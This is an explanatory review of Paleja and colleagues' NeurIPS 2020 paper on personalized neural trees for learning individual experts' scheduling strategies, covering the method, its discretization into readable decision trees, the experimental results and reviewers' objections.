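# Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling (Paleja, Silva, Chen and Gombolay, NeurIPS 2020)

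## The problem: learning to schedule from experts who work differently

*Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* is a machine-learning paper by Rohan Paleja, Andrew Silva, Letian Chen and Matthew Gombolay of the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented at NeurIPS 2020, one of the field's main conferences. It introduces the personalized neural tree, a model that learns how individual people schedule tasks from records of their decisions. After training, a simple procedure converts the model into an ordinary decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. The paper claims near-perfect accuracy in predicting the decisions of simulated schedulers, and 88.22% accuracy on a taxi-driving problem that uses data from people. Accuracy here means the share of held-out decisions that the model correctly predicts, not the quality of the schedules. The paper also claims, based on a user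 study, that people find the finished trees more interpretable and easier to use than neural networks.

### Why scheduling falls to experts

Scheduling means deciding who does which task, and when. Even one worker with 20 tasks has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. Real problems also have constraints. Some tasks have deadlines, some cannot start until a fixed time after another has finished (glue has to dry), and workers need time to travel between locations. These constraints interact, which makes the problem hard. Sending a worker to the nearest task saves travel, but may leave her at the wrong end of the factory when a deadline comes due. Problems of this kind are NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance exactly without the running time exploding as the instances get larger.

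*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) considers a hospital labour ward with about 10 nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients, over a 12-hour shift divided into minutes. In the worst case, a complete search for a workable schedule would take more than 2^1,000,000 steps. Yet one person, the "resource nurse", does this job on every shift. She assigns nurses to patients and patients to beds, calls in extra staff, and delays or speeds up planned inductions and caesareans, all from patient information on a whiteboard.

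People like the resource nurse cope by using rules of thumb, which give workable schedules but don't guarantee the best ones. Paleja and colleagues add that these rules differ from expert to expert. They say that factories and hospital wards commonly run well in completely different ways on different shifts, depending on who is in charge.

Experts are good at listing what they look at when they schedule but much worse at explaining how they weigh it, as Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues noted in *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016). This is why a computer should learn from what experts do, rather than be programmed with what they say in interviews.

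### Apprenticeship scheduling before 2020

Learning from demonstration trains a model to act as a person would, using recorded pairs of situations and actions. The demonstrator is the real or simulated person whose decisions are recorded. Apprenticeship scheduling applies this method to choosing which worker or machine does which task next.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the goal behind the recorded decisions and then plan towards it. Gombolay and colleagues decided against this approach in 2016 because it requires a model of the environment, and because the classical version repeatedly solves a planning problem, which becomes intractable with hundreds of tasks. They instead trained models to predict the action directly from the situation, and a decision tree worked best. A decision tree starts with a question about the current situation, such as "is the deadline less than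 ten minutes away?". Each answer leads either to another question or to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the decision. Standard algorithms build the tree from data by picking, at each point, the question that best separates the recorded cases.

The 2016 paper's central idea is to compare tasks in pairs. Suppose a scheduler picks task A, which is due in 10 minutes and 40 metres away, over task B, which is due in 30 minutes and 10 metres away. Subtracting B's numbers from A's gives (−20, +30), which becomes a training example labelled 1, for "preferred". Subtracting the other way gives (+20, −30), labelled 0. A single choice among 20 tasks yields 38 such examples, two for each of the 19 rejected tasks. Facts that are the same for every task, such as the workers' speed, would cancel out in the subtraction, so the method adds them to each example separately.

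A tree trained on these examples can compare any two tasks. The program compares each available task with all the others and chooses the one preferred in the most comparisons. A second model then predicts whether to start that task now or leave the worker idle. The same model works when the number of tasks changes from one problem to the next. The method also doesn't require information missing from the record, which shows that the expert preferred A to B and to C but not how B ranks against C. Paleja and colleagues kept this pairwise comparison in 2020 under the name "counterfactual reasoning".

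Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated expert. The tree picked the right task at the right time in 95% of the cases where the expert scheduled something, and correctly predicted idling in 96% of the cases where the expert did nothing. The first figure is the informative one because the expert idled at 96% of all recorded moments, so a program that never scheduled anything would have looked very accurate overall.

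In their second test, staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory played a game in which they deployed decoys to draw missiles away from a ship. The researchers took 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile, trained the tree on perfect games from 15 of them, and had it play the remaining one. They repeated this for each scenario. The tree averaged 87,540 points against 74,728 for the human players, and beat the average human score in 12 of the 16 scenarios.

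The result does not show that the tree outplayed its teachers, because the tree learned only from perfect games, while the human average included everyone's weaker ones. The reported p-value of 0.011 is also too low. The paper's formula gives the chance of winning more than 12 scenarios by luck, but the usual test uses the chance of winning 12 or more. That chance is about 0.038, which is still below the paper's threshold of 0.05.

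The 2018 journal article extended the work to the labour ward. Seven resource nurses made just over 3,000 decisions on a simulated ward. Gombolay and colleagues report that nurses and doctors in their study accepted 90% of the trained program's high-quality recommendations.

### What goes wrong when experts disagree

The 2016 method fits one tree to all the experts' decisions and has no input for which expert made each one, so in effect it assumes that all experts follow one strategy. The 2016 paper does not state this assumption. Paleja and colleagues infer it, and the method's design supports their reading.

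The assumption is easy to miss because the simulated expert of 2016 followed several rules. It minimized travel when workers were slow, favoured tasks that needed heavily used equipment when equipment was the bottleneck, and otherwise took the task with the earliest deadline. The data included both worker speed and demand for equipment, so the tree could learn when each rule applied. But when two nurses see the same whiteboard and choose differently, the information on it can't explain the difference.

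Paleja and colleagues illustrate the problem with drivers who teach an autonomous car to pass a slower one. Some pass on the left and others on the right. If a left turn of the wheel is coded as −1 and a right turn as +1, and half the drivers do each, a model that minimizes average squared error with a single number will output 0, and the car will drive straight into the vehicle ahead. Alternatively, the model learns only one habit, such as passing on the left, and fails to capture the other.

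The second failure is the relevant one for scheduling, because "task 3" and "task 11" have no average. If half the experts take the nearest task and half take the most urgent, a model that has no information about which expert is deciding can be right only half the time when those two rules disagree, however much data it has.

In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), Reviewer 4 objected to the driver example, pointing out that a single driver who passes on the left or right at random would cause the same problem. The reviewer attributed the problem to training a model to give the one action with the least error instead of a probability for each action, and cited a 2014 framework for learning from observation that had already addressed this. The published paper kept the example unchanged.

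I think the reviewer is right, so a personalized model can gain only from differences that stay stable within a person. If one driver always passes on the left and another always on the right, knowing who is driving is enough to predict the side. If a driver in effect flips a coin, knowing who it is doesn't help, and even the best possible model's predictions will be wrong half the time.

### Earlier methods for mixed demonstrations

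Researchers had worked on heterogeneous demonstrations, meaning recorded decisions from people with different strategies, before 2020. Paleja and colleagues compared their model with five methods besides the 2016 one, and their names recur throughout the results:

- Sammut and colleagues (1992) trained an autopilot from recordings of pilots, and their name stands in the comparison for a single model trained on everybody's decisions.
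- Nikolaidis and colleagues (2015) sort demonstrators into clusters by behaviour and then train a separate model for each cluster.
- Tamar and colleagues (2018) draw random samples during training to find the different intentions behind the demonstrations, which takes a lot of data.
- Hsiao and colleagues (2019) learn a categorical code, so that each demonstration belongs to one of a limited set of types.
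- InfoGAIL, by Li, Song and Ermon (2017), trains one network to produce behaviour that a second network cannot tell from the human recordings, and adds a discrete code whose value should be recoverable from the behaviour.

The first label, "Sammut et al.", is misleading. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, whose lead author was also Gombolay, reports that Sammut and colleagues noticed their pilots flew the same plan differently and trained a separate model for each pilot. They also used decision trees, whereas the supplement to Paleja and colleagues' preprint describes this baseline as a small neural network. The "Sammut et al." rows in the 2020 paper therefore give a useful minimum for comparison, but they don't test the method Sammut and colleagues used.

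Paleja and colleagues also compare their method with a reduced, offline version of InfoGAIL. They chose this version because, by their account, the original needs a simulator to practise in and a reward signal, and many real workplaces can supply neither.

Paleja and colleagues mostly criticize the remaining methods for how they divide people up. With k clusters, each model sees only about 1/k of the data, and nothing learned later can correct a bad clustering. A categorical code forces people into types even when they differ by degree, for instance in how much weight they put on distance. Paleja and colleagues wanted one model that learns from everyone, plus a few adjustable numbers per person. They also wanted a model that people can read, unlike InfoGAIL's neural network, because they consider this important in safety-critical and legally regulated work.

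### Soft decision trees

An ordinary decision tree is readable, but it is awkward to combine with adjustable numbers for each person. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how a small change to each number in the model would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers in the direction that reduces it. This fails on an ordinary tree because its tests are all-or-nothing. Moving a threshold from 10 minutes to 10.1 usually changes no decision, so the program can't calculate which direction would reduce the error.

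A soft decision tree removes the obstacle by taking each branch with a probability. A task due in 9 minutes might go down the "urgent" branch with probability 0.8 and down the other with probability 0.2. If the leaf on the urgent side gives a 0.9 probability that the expert picks the task, and the other leaf gives 0.3, the tree predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A small shift in the threshold changes this prediction slightly, so gradient descent can learn the threshold.

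Suárez and Lutsko described trees of this type in 1999 and called them "fuzzy decision trees". Silva and colleagues (2020) used them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and called them differentiable decision trees (DDTs), a name the scheduling paper also uses. The scheduling paper's personalized neural tree is a soft tree that also receives a short vector of numbers describing the demonstrator. Training adjusts the tree and the vectors together.

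### Publication and the question of novelty

Paleja, Silva and Gombolay posted the first preprint of the paper in June 2019 under a different title. It included a test on the video game StarCraft II but no user study. The January 2020 version added Chen as an author and took the present title. Paleja and colleagues presented the final paper as a poster at NeurIPS that December. All four reviewers recommended acceptance after reading the authors' response, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) calls the decision "a clear case".

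The reviewers disagreed about how novel the work was. Reviewer 1 listed several novel extensions and found that the authors gave enough credit for the many ideas they had borrowed. Reviewer 3 considered the novelty "somewhat limited" because the paper largely extends the 2016 method to experts who differ, but called the extension non-trivial, since it needed a new algorithm for learning trees with hidden variables for each demonstrator.

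That description seems fair. The pairwise comparisons and the use of decision trees for scheduling date from 2016, soft trees are older, and InfoGAIL had already trained a model so that a hidden code could be recovered from its behaviour. Paleja and colleagues added a way to learn a continuous description of each person inside a tree, and changed the tree's tests so that they can be converted to hard yes-or-no tests afterwards. Reviewer 4 thought these two contributions were unrelated and belonged in separate papers.

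## How a personalized neural tree learns and becomes an ordinary tree

The paper's smallest test problem is enough to show the whole method. A simulated person sees two inputs, x and z, and answers 0 or 1. The input x is 0 or 1, and z is a random number equally likely to be negative or positive. When x is 0, everyone answers 0. When x is 1, the answer depends on the person's hidden strategy, λ. People with λ = 1 answer 1 if z ≥ 0, and people with λ = 2 answer 1 if z < 0. Each person makes 20 decisions. The model's data identify which decisions come from the same person but never include λ.

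A model that knows nothing about the person can get every case with x = 0 right, but only half the cases with x = 1. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning from Heterogeneous Decision-Making via Personalized Embeddings* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, puts the accuracy of guessing at about 50% because it assumes that both answers are about equally common. That assumption holds only if x is 1 nearly all the time. If x were 0 in half the cases, a model that always answered 0 would be right 75% of the time.

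An ordinary tree can solve the problem once it has a number that describes the person, called the personalized embedding, ω. Suppose everyone with λ = 1 has ω = 1 and everyone with λ = 2 has ω = −1. The tree first tests whether x is 1. If not, the answer is 0. If so, it tests whether ω is above 0, and then tests z. For people with a positive ω, the answer is 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 if z < 0. For people with a negative ω, these answers are reversed.

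Nobody supplies these values of ω, so training has to find them along with the tree. The tree Paleja and colleagues trained on this problem was also much larger than necessary, with 32 leaves and two numbers per person.

### Inside a node

Each node in the personalized neural tree (PNT) calculates the probability that its test comes out true:

y = σ[α(ψ · (β ∘ [s, ω] − φ))]

- [s, ω] is the input: the numbers that describe the situation, followed by the person's ω. With a one-number ω, the small problem has the input (x, z, ω).
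- β contains a weight for each input, and φ a threshold for each input. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, so β ∘ [s, ω] − φ is a list of candidate tests, one per input. A positive entry means true.
- ψ contains an importance between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The dot product multiplies each candidate by its importance and adds up the results.
- α sets how sharply the node switches between false and true.
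- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns any number into a probability.

Older soft trees compare a weighted sum of all the inputs with a single threshold. The PNT gives each input its own threshold, but multiplying out its formula still gives a weighted sum minus a single number, so its soft nodes can't represent anything the older ones couldn't. The separate thresholds help when the PNT is converted to an ordinary tree, because conversion discards all but one input at each node. The remaining input keeps its own threshold instead of one fitted to the whole sum.

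A path can contain several tests, so the program multiplies the probabilities along each path to weight the leaf at its end. For example, a person with λ = 1 might face x = 1 and z = 0.5. The tree might give probability 0.95 to "x is 1", 0.9 to "ω is above 0" and, on that side, 0.9 to "z ≥ 0". On the other side of the ω test, it might give 0.1 to "z < 0". Two paths lead to the answer 1, so if each leaf predicts its answer with certainty, the probability of that answer is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.78. In the real model, each leaf has a probability for every possible action, and training adjusts these probabilities too.

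### What training minimizes

Training minimizes the sum of an action loss and a recovery loss. The action loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the tree gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, it is 0.25 if she answers 1 and 1.51 if she answers 0. Gradient descent changes the tree's weights and her ω to reduce this loss. Everyone starts with the same ω. But once ω has any effect on the tree's output, the decisions of people with λ = 1 and λ = 2 move their ω values in opposite directions, and the two groups separate.

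The recovery loss is meant to stop the tree from ignoring ω. A separate soft tree, q, estimates ω from the situation and the predicted action. The loss is the distance between this estimate and the person's current ω. A good estimate is possible only if people with different ω behave differently.

Paleja and colleagues derive this loss from mutual information, G(ω; τ) = H(ω) − H(ω|τ). Here H measures uncertainty and τ is the record of a person's situations and actions, so G is the amount by which the record reduces uncertainty about ω. Calculating G exactly would require the true probability of each ω given the record, which is unknown. Using q in its place gives a lower bound:

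G(ω; τ) ≥ E[log q(ω | s, a)] + H(ω)

E is an average over people and their predicted actions, a. The bound holds because the gap between the two sides measures the mismatch between q and the true probabilities, and this mismatch can't be negative. If q is a bell curve with a fixed spread, log q falls as the squared distance between ω and the estimate grows. Minimizing the squared error therefore raises the bound.

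According to the supplement, Paleja and colleagues set the spread to zero in all three main tests. The program then draws no random samples, and the recovery loss is close to plain regression, predicting ω from a situation and an action.

The loss also omits the bound's H(ω) term, which is high when people's values of ω are spread out. Because training adjusts ω as well as q, it could bring the recovery loss to zero by giving everyone the same ω, which would remove the personalization. Only the action loss prevents this. In the small problem, a case with x = 0 carries no information about the person, so q's best estimate is the average ω, and the recovery loss pulls each person's ω towards that average.

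For the scheduling and taxi tests, Paleja and colleagues found that training the main tree first and adding q later worked well. That result is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it. Their main comparison doesn't include a PNT without the recovery loss, so it's unclear how much the loss contributes.

### Comparing tasks with ω attached

For scheduling, the PNT keeps the pairwise comparisons used in 2016 and adds ω to each one. If person p picks task a over task a′, the example labelled 1 is [ω_p, x̄, x_a − x_a′], where x_a and x_a′ describe the two tasks and x̄ contains the facts common to all tasks. Like x̄, ω is not subtracted. A tree trained on these examples can test ω first, then compare deadlines for one person and distances for another.

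The trained tree gives f(a, a′, p), the probability that person p prefers task a to task a′. For each task, the program adds up the probabilities that the person prefers it to each of the others, then predicts the task with the highest total. Suppose the person prefers A to B with probability 0.8, A to C with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The totals are 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for A, 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for B and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for C, so the program predicts A.

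Reviewer 4 objected that this treats every task the person didn't choose as worse, even if she would have been equally happy with it. This is less of a problem with enough data, because if she picks A over B half the time in similar situations, the labels balance out and f settles near 0.5.

The small problem did not use comparisons of this kind because it has too few possible answers. In the taxi problem, the actions had no measurements to subtract, so Paleja and colleagues instead gave each action its own 0-or-1 column.

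### Adapting to a new person

For a new person, ω starts at the average of the training group. For each decision, the program predicts her action, observes what she does, and takes a gradient step on ω to reduce the action loss. The tree's weights stay frozen throughout. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, Paleja (2023) adds that q is not used at this stage.

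In the small problem, suppose the average ω is 0, halfway between the two groups. If the new person's first case has x = 0, the tree correctly predicts 0 but learns essentially nothing about her, because everyone gives that answer when x = 0. If the next case has x = 1 and z = 0.7, the tree gives each answer a probability of about one half. If she answers 1, the update moves ω towards the λ = 1 group. In principle this one case is enough to identify her strategy, but a gradient step moves ω only part of the way, so good predictions may take several informative cases.

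To Reviewer 4 this looked like ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning, and the reviewer asked whether problems had come up when the weights weren't frozen. Paleja and colleagues give several reasons for freezing them in the supplement, but no experiment:

- Changing both the weights and ω might be unstable, because the training objective is "min-max".
- Freezing the weights avoids overfitting.
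- It preserves the link between ω and behaviour. If the weights changed, q would need retraining.
- It keeps the readable tree intact while ω varies.

Overfitting is the most convincing reason to freeze the tree. In the small problem, the tree has more than 400 adjustable numbers and ω has only two, while a new person provides only 20 decisions. Freezing also means that everyone shares one tree, so a reader doesn't have to learn a new one for each person. The instability argument is weaker because the published algorithm adds the two losses and minimizes the total, whereas in a min-max objective one part of a model is trained to increase what another part is trained to reduce.

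### Discretization, and how it can reverse a decision

After training, discretization turns the soft tree into an ordinary one. In each node, the program sets the largest entry of ψ to 1 and the others to 0, so the node uses only one input. It then lets α go to infinity, which makes the probability of "true" either 0 or 1. In each leaf, it keeps only the most probable action. For example, a node that keeps an input with weight 2 and threshold 1 becomes the test "is this input above 0.5?".

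Each of these steps discards information, and together they can reverse a decision. Suppose a node has three candidate tests with values (−0.5, 1.2, 0.4), importances ψ = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and steepness α = 5. The weighted sum is −0.2 + 0.42 + 0.1 = 0.32. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.6, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.83 for "true". Discretization keeps only the first candidate, which has the largest importance. Its value is −0.5, so the hard node returns "false", even though the two discarded candidates together outweighed it in the sum.

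Converting the soft tree to a hard one can change the chosen action even when a node depends on only one input. Suppose the soft node gives "true" a probability of 0.6, and action A has a probability of 0.55 in the "true" leaf and 0.1 in the "false" leaf. The soft tree gives A a probability of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, so with two possible actions it picks B. The hard tree goes to the "true" leaf and picks A.

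Reviewer 4 asked about the leaves in particular, since ordinary decision trees often keep a mix of labels there. Keeping a mix would help when the top action is only slightly more likely than the next one. The authors replied that they had used only the top action so far and would explore sampling from the leaf's probabilities in future work.

### Keeping the tree hard during training

Paleja, Niu and colleagues criticized conversion after training in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), citing the scheduling paper as an example. Paleja repeats the criticism in his thesis, writing that the converted tree is "inconsistent with the original DDT" because of the steps that keep only the largest value and the jump to infinite steepness. The readable tree may therefore perform worse, and it doesn't represent the model that training produced. The thesis's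 earlier chapter on the PNT still calls the discretized tree "a simple yet powerful decision tree".

How much the inconsistency matters depends on which tree is used to make decisions. If a hospital used the hard tree, anyone reading it could see the exact rules behind each decision, and the only risk would be that the decisions were worse than the soft tree's. If it used the soft tree and showed staff the hard one as an explanation, the explanation would sometimes be wrong.

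The 2022 paper's alternative is the interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT), which uses hard tests from the start of training. A hard test normally provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. ICCTs therefore use the "straight-through trick", in which the program makes each decision with the hard test but calculates gradients as if the test were soft.

In the paper's example, a node has inputs (2, 3), weights (2, 1) and threshold 1. The program keeps only the larger weight and calculates 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The sigmoid gives 0.95, which the program rounds up to "true". The gradient still reaches the weight that the program left out, so the node can switch to a different input later in training. Training therefore improves the same tree that people read afterwards.

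In a simulated lane-keeping task, where the model steers a car along a curving road, Paleja and colleagues report an average reward of 464.7 for a soft tree with 16 leaves and −43,526 for the same tree after conversion. An ICCT of the same size as the converted tree, with a fixed steering output at each leaf, scored 374.2. Replacing the fixed outputs with formulas that use all the inputs raised the score to 476.6 but made the tree harder to read.

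The driving test shows that conversion can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how much conversion harms a PNT. Its soft tree followed an older design without a separate threshold for each input. Steering errors also build up, since each one changes the situations that follow, whereas the scheduling tests score each decision separately. Conversion reduced the PNT's accuracy little or not at all on the simulated scheduling problems and by about ten percentage points on the taxi data.

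*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that a hard tree can do much worse than the soft tree it came from. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports that discretization cut a soft tree's reward from 500 to 128 on a pole-balancing task, while a tree optimized directly in its hard form scored 500 in both validation and the final test.

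ICCTs don't replace the PNT, because they learn by trial and error and have no ω. But in Paleja and colleagues' earlier version of the PNT, as in ICCTs, each node used only its most important input whenever it made a prediction, even during training. The published paper describes this selection as a step after training.

### What the finished tree leaves unexplained

ω is a number without a name. A node in the finished tree might test whether the first entry of ω is above 0.3, but nothing in the tree explains what a high value means. Even the sign is arbitrary, since flipping it for everyone and adjusting the tests to match would leave all the predictions unchanged. In the small problem, a reader can work out the meaning by comparing the two branches below the ω test. That is much harder in a large tree that tests three such numbers in several places.

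The tree is easier to read for a single person. Once that person's ω is fixed, every test on ω has a known answer and can be removed. For someone with λ = 1, the small tree shrinks to two tests: whether x equals 1 and whether z is at least 0.

Reviewer 2 asked how the trained models' behaviour differed from person to person in the experiments. The authors replied that the discretized trees contain tests on ω and pointed to a diagram in the supplement. The reviewer later explained that this didn't answer the question. A useful answer would have been, for example, that the taxi model visits two places in one order for one driver and in the reverse order for another.

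The discretized tree also can't infer a new person's ω, because its all-or-nothing tests provide no gradient. According to a footnote in the paper, the original soft PNT has to infer ω, either beforehand or while the discretized tree is running. People can therefore read the rules for each value of ω, but they can't easily read the soft PNT that chooses each person's value.

In the supplement, Paleja and colleagues propose to fix this by discretizing q, so that a second readable tree would estimate ω from a single situation and action. One decision may not be enough, however. In the small problem, the action gives no information about the person if x = 0. The 2023 thesis still uses the soft PNT for this step.

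### Whether the two aims belong together

Reviewer 4 objected that personalization and interpretability are unrelated. Paleja and colleagues replied that the two aims support each other, because the tree structure and personalization each improve accuracy when combined with the other.

The reviewer has a good case that either part can work alone. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already converted soft trees without ω into ordinary trees. For their user study, Paleja and colleagues attached ω to an ordinary neural network, which reached near-perfect accuracy on a small scheduling problem with three tasks. The authors' reply is about accuracy, but testing it would have required running a neural network with ω on the full scheduling problem, and their main comparison doesn't include one. The two aims also conflict in one respect, because inferring ω depends on the gradients that discretization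 removes.

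## How well the trees predicted decisions in four tests

Paleja and colleagues tested the PNT on the two-strategy problem, a simulated scheduling problem and a taxi problem, and added a small test with a table-tennis robot in the supplement. Every score is a prediction accuracy. The main results for the first three tests, in per cent, are:

| Model | Two strategies | Scheduling | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
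| PNT | 97.30 ± 0.3 | 96.13 ± 2.3 | 88.22 ± 0.6 |
| Discretized tree | 96.13 ± 2.5 | 99.66 ± 0.5 | 77.73 ± 1.9 |
| Ordinary tree given ω | 53.66 ± 2.4 | 32.85 ± 0.1 | 87.85 ± 0.5 |
| Soft tree without ω | 55.28 ± 1.8 | 52.35 ± 0.7 | 76.70 ± 0.7 |
| Gombolay and colleagues (2016) | 55.76 ± 1.4 | 45.50 ± 2.0 | 75.88 ± 0.7 |
| InfoGAIL | 54.66 ± 3.4 | 25.72 ± 5.5 | 75.51 ± 0.8 |

The third row shows a standard decision tree that also receives the ω values the PNT learned. The scores come from cross-validation, which repeats each test on different splits of the data. The paper doesn't define the ± margins, so they are only a rough guide to how much a score might vary.

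### The two-strategy problem

Each model learned from 50 sets of 20 decisions and then predicted another 50 sets. The PNT got 97.30% right. (This figure is 95.30% in the paper's text, but 97.30% in its table and in the response to the reviewers.) Every model except the PNT and its discretized tree scored between 53% and 57%.

Without information about the person's strategy, a model can do no better than chance when x is 1, so its best possible accuracy is 1 − P(x=1)/2. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how often x is 1. If it were half the time, the limit would be 75%, and all the other methods would have missed the rule "answer 0 when x is 0". An ordinary decision tree learns a rule like that easily, yet the one tested here scored 55.76%. The other methods were therefore probably already close to the limit, which would put P(x=1) at about 0.88. The gap of about 40 points then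 measures how much knowing the strategy improves accuracy.

The PNT has to guess a new person's first informative answer. This causes half an error on average in 20 decisions, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If the score counts every decision from the first one on, no model could average more than 97.5%, so the PNT's 97.30% is almost the highest average possible.

The 53.66% for the ordinary tree given ω is odd, because a small ordinary tree with the right ω can solve this problem completely. The likely cause is that standard algorithms build a tree one question at a time, picking whichever question best separates the cases. When x is 1, knowing only ω or only the sign of z leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so neither looks useful as the first question, even though the two together settle the answer. Gradient descent adjusts all the questions at once and can find the pair.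 Even so, Paleja, Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Personalized Apprenticeship Learning from Heterogeneous Decision-Makers*, an early preprint of the paper, report 77.70% for an ordinary tree that received ω from a neural network.

According to the published text, the discretized tree outperformed other readable models by 42.57 points in this test and 38.01 points in the scheduling test. The first figure should be 42.47 (96.13 − 53.66), and the second does not match any difference between results in the table.

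### Simulated scheduling

In the second test, two agents must complete 20 tasks with deadlines, waiting times and travel times, and can't be in the same place at once. A simulated scheduler always picks the task with the highest value of

ρ₁ × (deadline score) + ρ₂ × (distance score) ± (task number)

The deadline score favours urgent tasks and the distance score favours near ones. Each scheduler has her own random weights, ρ₁ and ρ₂, and a random sign that decides whether she prefers high or low task numbers. If tasks 4 and 15 tie on deadline and distance, a scheduler who prefers high numbers takes 15. The models learned from 150 schedules (3,000 decisions) and predicted the choices of 100 new schedulers.

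The PNT scored 96.13%. A soft tree without ω scored 52.35%, so personalization looks essential. But the "Sammut et al." and "Nikolaidis et al." baselines both scored exactly 5.00%, with a margin of zero. A model would get that score by predicting the same task at every step, because each of the 20 tasks comes up once per schedule. Guessing at random among the unfinished tasks would score about 18%, since the chance of being right rises from one in 20 for the first task to certainty for the last. The methods of Tamar and colleagues (9.78%) and Hsiao and colleagues (11.25%) also scored below that. Disagreement between schedulers can't explain such low scores. These networks had apparently not learned to rule out finished tasks.

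The soft tree's 52.35% is also a reason to doubt how varied the schedulers were. The supplement doesn't give the distribution of the weights, and the task number has no weight of its own, so the task number could easily dominate the sum. Suppose it did, and half the schedulers always took the lowest-numbered remaining task while the other half took the highest. A model that always predicted the lowest would be right every time for the first half, and only on the last of the 20 tasks for the second, for an average of 52.5%. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the scheduling test is largely another two-strategy problem, and it is little evidence of whether ω can capture people who differ by degree, which was the main argument for using continuous numbers instead of types.

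The discretized tree scored 99.66%, higher than the PNT it came from. Reviewer 3 suggested that a simpler model overfits less. Or the discretized tree may have started with a better estimate of ω, which the soft PNT infers for it, possibly beforehand. In a similar comparison in the 2019 preprint, Paleja and colleagues inferred each ω from the test decisions and then scored an ordinary tree on those same decisions. If they did this again in 2020, the discretized tree had the inferred ω from the first decision, whereas the PNT made its early decisions while still inferring the demonstrator's ω.

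### Less data, noisier data and the model's own mistakes

In the supplement, Paleja and colleagues vary the number of training schedules (2, 5, 15 and 150) and replace some of the recorded choices with wrong ones. With clean data, going from 15 schedules to 150 raised accuracy by only about two points. They take this as evidence that the method needs little data. The result supports that claim, at least for these schedulers, but it would also occur if the schedulers' underlying rule were simple.

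Noise had little effect on models trained on 2, 5 or 15 schedules. Accuracy at a given noise level fell as the number of schedules grew, although more data normally makes a model more resistant to noise. Paleja et al. suggest that more schedules include more cases in which the PNT can't distinguish between kinds of people, so the values of ω spread out and noise makes them harder to organize. They report no test of this explanation. The finding matters because they cited the noise analysis when Reviewer 4 asked about people who might equally well have chosen another task, and because a hospital that collected more records would be moving toward the conditions in which noise did more harm.

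All of these scores measure one decision at a time, in situations that the demonstrator's own earlier choices created. A model that runs the schedule will eventually make a choice the demonstrator wouldn't have made, and then face a situation unlike any in its training data. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2010, addresses this problem by letting the model act, asking the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, and adding her answers to the training data.

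Paleja and colleagues compared two PNTs trained with DAgger. One first learned from 150 recorded schedules and then had 500 DAgger episodes, while the other started from random weights and had 650 episodes. The first completed 28.57% more schedules and got through 12.5% more tasks before failing. The paper gives no counts or margins for these figures. Since 28.57% is two sevenths, the difference could be as small as nine completed schedules against seven. The result suggests that starting from recorded schedules helps, but the test includes no other method. It also uses a simulated expert, which avoids the problem of fatigue. With 20 tasks per schedule, 500 episodes could require up to 10,000 decisions from a real nurse.

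### The taxi problem

The taxi test has a city, a village and an airport. The driver has to pick up a passenger in either the city or the village. The city always has a passenger, but traffic on the way in can take up to 60 minutes. The road to the village is clear, but the driver may have to wait there for up to 60 minutes, and she only learns how long when she arrives.

For this test, Paleja and colleagues asked people to give their strategies as decision trees. The questions in the trees concern traffic, waiting time and current location, and the leaves are actions such as "Drive to the City" or "Wait for Passenger". They collected 98 trees and discarded 28 that did not produce successful trips. A program then followed the remaining 70 trees to generate 25 training trips and 25 test trips per person. So the models predicted new trips by people they had already learned from, whereas the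 scheduling test used new schedulers.

The PNT scored 88.22%. Most of the other models, including a soft tree without ω, scored between 74% and 77%, which is probably close to the limit for a model that doesn't know who is driving. Compared with that limit, ω removed about half of the remaining errors. This is the best evidence in the paper that ω can capture differences between real people.

Converting the PNT to a readable tree then lost nearly all of the gain. The discretized tree scored 77.73% (±1.9), a drop of more than ten points. That is one point ahead of the soft tree without ω and a point and a half ahead of Hsiao and colleagues' method. The paper states that the discretized tree "again outperforms all baselines from prior work", but a lead that small could be due to chance. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The tree's size may have contributed, since the taxi PNT had up to 128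 leaves, against 32 in the first two tests, and therefore many more nodes where conversion could change the outcome.

The ordinary tree given ω scored 87.85%, almost the same as the PNT. So the taxi problem does have an accurate, readable tree, but getting it means taking ω from the PNT and training a new tree from scratch. The same approach failed badly in the other two tests, so anyone using the method would have to try both kinds of tree and keep the better one.

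In the paper's reviews, Reviewer 4 objected to calling the taxi data "real-world data" because the taxi problem is a toy problem. Paleja and colleagues answered that the trees people had written were extremely diverse even for such a simple task, and that the scheduling test covered more complex situations. The reviewer then clarified that small tests were fine and that the complaint was about the wording. The published paper still uses the phrase in its abstract and in the heading for the test.

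The source of the taxi data is a bigger problem than the size of the task. Apprenticeship scheduling is supposed to learn from what experts do, but the taxi data record what people said they would do. A program that follows a written tree is also perfectly consistent, and its rules have the form that a tree model is built to learn, so observed drivers would probably be harder to predict.

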